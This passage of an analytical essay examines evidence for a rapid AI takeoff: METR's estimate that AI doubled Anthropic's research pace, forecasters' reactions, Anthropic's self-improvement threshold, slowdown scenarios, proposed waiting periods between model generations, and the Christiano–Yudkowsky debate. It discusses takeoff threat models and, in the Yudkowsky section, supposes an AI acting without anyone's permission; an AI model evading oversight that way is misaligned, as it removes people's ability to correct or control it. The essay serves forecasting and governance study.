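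Even the lower rows of the table are hard to reconcile with Naam's estimate, which implied that models had made researchers only 1.3 to 1.7 times as productive over roughly the same period.

### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra says some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year," assuming the acceleration compounds.

Rodriguez gives a sequence that shows how this could happen so soon. Anthropic has just made two years of progress in one year. Suppose the next two years' worth takes six months, and the three steps after that, each also worth two years, take three months, six weeks and about three weeks. Anthropic would then have made eight more years of progress, measured at its old pace, in just over 11 months. If each step took 80% as long as the one before instead of half, the same progress would take 28 months. If the pace stayed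 at twice the old rate, it would take four years.

METR's index estimate cannot distinguish these cases because it compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate afterwards. This measures how much growth accelerated, but not whether growth is still accelerating. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, but one year of faster growth is very little data for estimating how growth will change next.

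Cotra's argument about diminishing returns also makes her extrapolation harder to defend. If AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old pace, it has to grow even faster for progress to accelerate further. That could happen, since each new model may help much more than the last, and the self-reported gain at Anthropic doubled within months. But the extrapolation depends on that growth continuing in the parts of research where AI now contributes least, including choosing research directions.

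Several forecasters changed their minds anyway. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong and that the report makes superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Shlegeris puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Christiano, who made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon, though that is compatible with a smooth curve.

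In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also thinks the report should have surprised people less, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a similar acceleration.

### How this compares with *AI 2027*

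*AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, had forecast such an acceleration slightly later. In the scenario, as summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, then become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

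The scenario expresses AI's contribution as a multiplier on algorithmic progress, the rate at which software improves. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. By January 2027, the leading company's older system can double the pace and its newest can triple it. METR measured overall progress, so its figure must be converted before it can be compared with the scenario's. By Cotra's reasoning, twice the overall pace means software is improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which puts Anthropic about three months ahead of the scenario in October 2026. On Ord's reading, software is improving 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which is roughly on schedule.

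This is a good result for a forecast made in 2025, when many people thought it was absurdly fast. But the scenario's most extreme predictions are about later stages, when the multiplier keeps climbing, so a company could match the forecast for late 2026 and still fall far behind it in 2027.

### Other companies and public benchmarks

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and the evidence from OpenAI looks different. Naam reads models' results on OpenAI's own research tasks as flat. This fits his finding that the length of real tasks that models complete reliably at OpenAI grew slowly from June to October. If AI were making OpenAI's research several times as productive, one might expect models to be taking over longer pieces of it.

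That doesn't necessarily follow if AI helps mainly as an assistant, because a researcher who can try ten ideas in a day instead of one gains a lot even if the model still fails at week-long projects. The period is also short, and progress at the two companies may differ. But these results come from real research, whereas METR's published index consists of benchmark tasks. They are a good reason not to assume that the whole field has accelerated as much as Anthropic.

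Public measures show no clear new acceleration to match METR's. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures by fitting several curves to past results and comparing how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which arrived before AI was doing much research.

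A recent acceleration at Anthropic might not yet show up in public for two plausible reasons. First, its most capable models are unreleased, and benchmarks measure research that people finished months earlier. Second, Epoch's trend follows the best available model, whichever company made it, so if Anthropic started behind its rivals, it could improve twice as fast as before without changing the trend until it overtook them. Under either explanation, the public trend should steepen during 2027 if the acceleration continues. If the trend does not steepen, Ord's lower figure or a temporary catch-up will look more likely.

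Other companies have said that AI is helping them build AI. The therandomarchivist newsletter post *2027* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already improving the company's training and release speed. It also reports that on 17 November OpenAI classified its newest Astra model as having "High" capability for AI self-improvement. These statements suggest that the feedback loop is not unique to Anthropic, but they do not measure its strength.

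### Anthropic's decision on its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would make in two years at its baseline pace. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must be likely to produce still greater acceleration. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, which Cotra's calculation shows would not be enough to meet the threshold.

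In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR reviewed an unredacted version and calculated that the company's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that view. The index alone could not show whether the acceleration was above or below two, because its confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

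Anthropic changed its position in November while preparing to sell shares to the public. In a version of its prospectus filed early that month, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and stated, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors it had determined that the company had met the threshold. This supersedes the August finding, but Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

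The share sale gives Anthropic a reason to make its progress look fast. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the price range announced on the same day valued the company at up to about $1.02 trillion. But a company can face legal action for misleading investors in a prospectus, and this determination raises awkward questions about Anthropic's safety plans. METR's assessment is better evidence because METR was not selling shares.

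Under the policy, a single model would also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to this. The company therefore expects AI to double its pace of progress well before AI can do all the research.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the acceleration within weeks. The prospectus does not identify the future models behind the company's decision, or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them and when. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for those models, along with other evidence, from METR's report.

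## Whether slower progress would defeat the case for rapid takeoff

Anthropic's acceleration may not last, and supplies of text, chips and money will probably tighten around the end of the decade. Many people would take a slowdown as proof that no rapid takeoff is coming. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. A rapid takeoff can happen only if AI keeps improving fast.
2. AI will not keep improving fast.
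3. Therefore there will be no rapid takeoff.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is too strong. For the feedback loop to start, AI has to keep improving until it can do AI research, but it doesn't have to get there quickly. The length of a takeoff depends on what happens after AI reaches about human level. Growth rates in earlier years are only indirect evidence about that, so the cause of a slowdown matters more than the slowdown itself.

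### If language models stall

If language models stop improving at the level of a good research assistant who always needs direction, the scaling route fails, because the models never learn to do the whole job of AI research. Nearly all the measurements that favour a rapid takeoff, from time horizons to Anthropic's capability index, would then be measurements of a method that stopped improving before it could do that job.

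Slower progress in language models would leave the breakthrough route open, since Byrnes's brain-like method does not depend on them. Suppose someone gives rapid takeoff by 2040 a 60% chance, with 50 points for language models and 10 for a new paradigm. If language models stall, she has to remove those 50 points and rescale the remaining 50, which are 10 for a new paradigm and 40 for no rapid takeoff. Her estimate falls to 20%, a third of what it was but still well above zero.

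A takeoff that came after a stall would probably be more abrupt. If a new method arrived during a flat trend instead of the rising one Greenblatt has in mind, the same gains would equal many more years of progress on that trend.

Slower progress might also leave more unused hardware. If companies kept their chip budgets constant for ten years and computation kept getting 1.3 times cheaper each year, the same money would then buy about 14 times as much computing power. Whoever found the missing method at that point could run 14 times as many copies. But a long stall could ruin the companies that buy the chips, so the stock of unused hardware would grow only if language models stayed useful enough to pay for new data centres.

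### If progress continues slowly

AI might instead keep improving at a fraction of today's rate and not become able to do AI research until, say, 2040. The takeoff would start later, but it could still be rapid.

Progress can slow because companies stop adding researchers and chips. If r is 1.4 and the research effort stays constant, each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.64 times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the sixth takes about six years. Progress would appear to be stopping, but r would not have changed, and full automation could still start an acceleration.

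The table shows how long ten further doublings would take from that point if automation multiplied useful research effort by 10 or 100 in one step and the loop then ran on a fixed stock of chips.

| r | Effort multiplied by 10 | Effort multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.9 years | 3.5 months |
| 1 | 6 years | 7 months |
| 0.7 | 32 years | 3.2 years |

The initial boost matters about as much as r. With a large enough boost, software could become 1,000 times as efficient in about three years even if r were only 0.7 and the loop were weakening throughout. A late takeoff might get a larger boost than an early one, since the world would have more chips to run automated researchers on. But if progress had slowed because experiments had become too expensive, adding researchers would help much less, and even a tenfold boost could be unachievable.

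Slow progress would probably also make automation gradual. If AI took over another tenth of research work every two years and did its share almost instantly, research would go twice as fast after 10 years, five times as fast after 16 and ten times as fast after 18. Researchers would use up many of the easier ideas during those years, which would weaken the final acceleration. The pace would still change most in the last few years, because the work not yet automated limits the overall speed.

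A slowdown weakens the case for rapid takeoff much more if research inputs keep growing at their earlier pace than if their growth slows too. Suppose efficiency has been growing threefold a year while research inputs grow 2.4-fold, which implies an r of about 1.25. If efficiency growth drops to 1.5-fold and inputs keep their pace, r drops to about 0.5. If input growth also drops, to 1.4-fold, r is still about 1.2. The two slowdowns would look identical on a chart of AI capabilities, so a forecaster would need figures on staff and computing power to tell them apart.

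### If abilities outrun their use

New abilities may also take a long time to change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor argued this in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. According to a course page from Aalborg University, they see AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, with effects that will unfold gradually over decades.

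They base this on how earlier technologies spread. Narayanan's slides on the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion covers early adoption and then the slower process of people adapting how they work. Narayanan points to a big gap between models and products, and adds that evaluating a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

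None of this requires models to stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled when interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they suggest that anyone GPT-5 nudged towards their view may not quite have understood it.

The main reply is that AI research needs very little outside adoption. A company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for a hospital to buy it or a regulator to approve it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes heavy internal use of this kind. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that a self-improvement loop will start within 2 to 10 years and produce models so capable that today's arguments about what AI cannot do will no longer apply.

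A comment by Christiano on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* also supports this reply. He notes that very few people work on AI research, whereas a large share of AI systems might. If half of all AI labour went into AI research, progress would accelerate noticeably once AI did the work of millions of people, not billions. Ten million is well under 1% of the world's workers, so AI could be speeding up AI research substantially while it was still a minor part of the economy.

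The reply has two weak points. First, research companies are organizations too, and Naam's figures suggest that OpenAI has the same gap between what a model can do on a test and what it does reliably at work. Second, outside customers pay for the chips. If they adopt AI slowly, revenue may fall short before models can do the research, and training budgets will stop growing earlier. Slow adoption matters much less once research is fully automated, because the loop can run for a while on chips the company already owns.

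Slow diffusion would therefore delay the effects of a takeoff in abilities more than it would prevent the takeoff itself. It is a good reason not to expect the whole economy to change within months. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, adds that gradual effects would not make AI an ordinary technology, and that AI can be categorically different from earlier technologies without a takeoff as fast as the one Bostrom describes.

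### If people slow it down on purpose

The previous three slowdowns would happen whether or not anyone wanted them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a deliberate one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, thinks its benefits are great, and believes developers can make it safe. But he thinks the field should now slow down enough to do so.

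The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the co-founder argued in his first essay on the subject, in September, that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time well. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who compares AI to a car to explain how this kind of pacing differs from a pause. A pause means braking, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000, or at least being able to turn the engine off.

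Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, while it improves the model's alignment and the protection of its weights (the trained parameters). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to safety and related work, and is moving over 100 more.

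Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art. During that time, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable, though staff may still use it for safety and security research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days after a large gain in capability, with a public authority able to extend it. Anthropic's own wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

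Moving a training run mainly changes when a model appears, but a waiting period affects the loop itself. Rodriguez's sequence of four shrinking steps, from six months down to three weeks, adds up to just over 11 months. If each step needed a new model and all research stopped during each wait, a 14-day waiting period would stretch the total to 13 months and a 90-day one to 23. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

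A fixed wait has more effect as the loop speeds up. It adds little to a six-month step, but a 90-day wait is four times as long as a three-week step. With a 14-day wait, one generation of AI could help build the next at most 26 times a year, and with the longer waits, four to six times. If each generation doubled software efficiency, software would still improve 16- to 64-fold a year under the proposed law, compared with about threefold by several recent estimates. So the law could prevent runaway acceleration and still allow a rapid takeoff. Companies could partly get around it by putting more improvements into each generation.

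Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the voluntary rule hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 84 days. He would prefer that Anthropic stop.

Outsiders also cannot check the rule. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. The post accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its October prospectus.

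There is also no law yet. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Some politicians want to go much further than Amodei. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

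A badly designed pause could make the later takeoff more abrupt. Suppose governments banned the largest training runs for two years but let chip production and research on small models continue at recent rates. Computing power would grow about sixfold and algorithms would become nine times as efficient. When the ban ended, a company could train a model with over 50 times the effective compute of the last one in a single step. A pause would avoid this if it also covered chips and algorithms, or if companies had to scale up gradually afterwards.

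### Why smooth scaling doesn't imply a slow takeoff

The opposite objection starts from the success of scaling laws. If every tenfold increase in compute improves a model by a small, predictable amount, it seems that progress should stay gradual and leave people time to adjust. But gradual growth can still become extremely fast. Take a quantity A that starts at 1 and whose yearly growth rate is always one eighth of its current size:

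dA/dt = A²/8, which gives A = 8/(8 − t)

with t in years. This is a hyperbolic curve, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Time from the start | A | Length of the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 | 4 years |
| 6 years | 4 | 2 years |
| 7 years | 8 | 1 year |
| 7 years 6 months | 16 | 6 months |
| 7 years 9 months | 32 | 3 months |
| 7 years 10½ months | 64 | 6½ weeks |
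| 7 years 11¼ months | 128 | 3 weeks |

The curve in the table has no gap or kink. If A were world output, this would count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test, because a four-year doubling is complete two years before the first one-year doubling begins. But the last three doublings together take just over five months. If a company released nothing during that time, outsiders would see an eightfold jump at its next release.

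The formula gives an infinite value at eight years, so it must fail before then. It also assumes an unusually strong acceleration, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last. With the numbers Chan and colleagues use, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so the doubling time would shrink from four years to three weeks after about 15 further doublings instead of six.

Scaling laws are compatible with such a curve because they relate loss to compute, not to time. With the Chinchilla exponent, halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much effective compute, or six and a half doublings. Under the same scaling law, this takes a little over three years if effective compute doubles every six months, and less than five months if it doubles every three weeks.

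This regularity counts against a sudden jump from present methods, but it is weak evidence about what happens after AI takes over the research. Progress has been steady partly because budgets, chip supplies and the number of skilled researchers grow at limited rates. Automation would remove the limit on researchers. A new way of learning could also follow a different scaling curve.

### Larger effects, earlier

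Christiano thinks a gradual takeoff would mean AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner, because weaker systems would already be very valuable before superintelligence arrives. He disagrees with people who find a gradual takeoff reassuring because it sounds further away. In his view, people who expect slow and fast takeoffs roughly agree about a world with superintelligence, but disagree about the world just before it.

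Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed this claim in a written debate. Yudkowsky called it disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI to have its large effects later, counting from today. He said the date at which superintelligence becomes possible depends on how hard intelligence is to build, rather than being fixed. On his graph, the slow path starts rising shortly before the fast path peaks and reaches the top later.

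Christiano and Yudkowsky are each right about a different comparison. If superintelligence arrives in 2035 either way, AI has larger effects in 2033 on the gradual path than on the sudden one. If a sudden breakthrough would have brought superintelligence in 2030, the gradual path delays it and its effects. Christiano's comparison is more useful for estimating how much warning to expect, and Yudkowsky's for estimating how many years are left.

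Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker AI would have large effects, because institutions would obstruct it. He argued that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little, since design is no longer what delays vaccines. During Covid, governments did not speed up their procedures or build factories nearly as fast as he thought they should. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about diffusion, but Yudkowsky uses his to argue for a sudden takeoff. If slow adoption hides growing abilities, people may notice very little until an AI can act without anyone's permission.

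Christiano later proposed revenue as a test. If general AI earned tens of trillions of dollars a year before it transformed the world, he thought a slow takeoff by his definition would be very likely. If it earned only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff counted as slow would depend on how one valued investment in AI. Spending on AI in 2026 shows that AI can have large economic effects well before superintelligence, as Christiano expected, but it does not establish whether takeoff will be slow by his definition.

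In the same comment, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as he defined it, from 30% to 40–50%. Most of that probability was for cases close to the boundary between slow and fast, and he gave the most abrupt scenarios less than 10%. So one can expect gradual progress with some confidence and still think the last part may go very quickly.

### Whether steady progress would matter as much

The economist Noah Smith doubts that the debate about an intelligence explosion is the right one. He argues that if AI can start an explosion once it reaches some threshold, slower progress only postpones the explosion. Halving the pace might delay it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he does not believe anyone could arrange one. He also expects an explosion to outpace human safety research immediately, so he sees little use in the extra years.

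Steady progress may bring much the same result as a rapid takeoff. Smith points out that nobody calls AI's rapid rise in mathematics an intelligence explosion, and he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within fairly few years at the present rate. He also expects sudden economic effects in particular lines of work, because businesses tend to adopt a technology quickly once it becomes worth the cost. Productivity there then rises fast and soon levels off.

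METR's measurements give some support to this. If the time horizon started at 16 hours and doubled every four months, with no further acceleration, after three years it would reach about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work. If AI went from about human level to far above it on such a path, takeoff would be rapid in the sense of lasting a few years at most, even if automated research never sped itself up.

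The speed of progress would still matter a good deal. A company six months ahead of its rivals today leads by half a year of progress. If the pace rose tenfold and the company stayed six months ahead, it would lead by five years of progress at today's pace. People would also have correspondingly less time to notice a mistake before AI became much more capable. Smith also considers only policies that slow progress before the threshold. A rule about when new models may work on their successors would still apply after the threshold, so it could in principle change how fast an explosion went as well as when it began.

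### Likelihood, speed and date

A slowdown makes a rapid takeoff less likely if it is evidence that AI cannot learn to do research, or that automated research would not produce enough progress to sustain itself. A lasting stall in language models is evidence of the first, though a new paradigm could still succeed. Falling efficiency gains despite growing research inputs are evidence of the second. An effective, lasting ban on superintelligence would also make a rapid takeoff less likely.

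Other slowdowns would leave a takeoff possible but make it longer. Automating research gradually would spread some of the acceleration over many years. A shortage of computing power for experiments would reduce the boost from extra researchers, and a severe enough shortage would also stop the loop. Long waits between generations of models would slow the takeoff too, if every leading company observed them.

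Flat budgets, scarcer chips and a postponed training run mostly delay the point at which AI can do the research. They are not evidence that r is low. Slow adoption can cause the same delay by reducing the money available for training, but it mainly affects how soon a takeoff changes everyday life. Williams, who is sceptical of imminent superintelligence, similarly thinks the best sceptical arguments count at most against the predicted speed and scale of change, not its direction.
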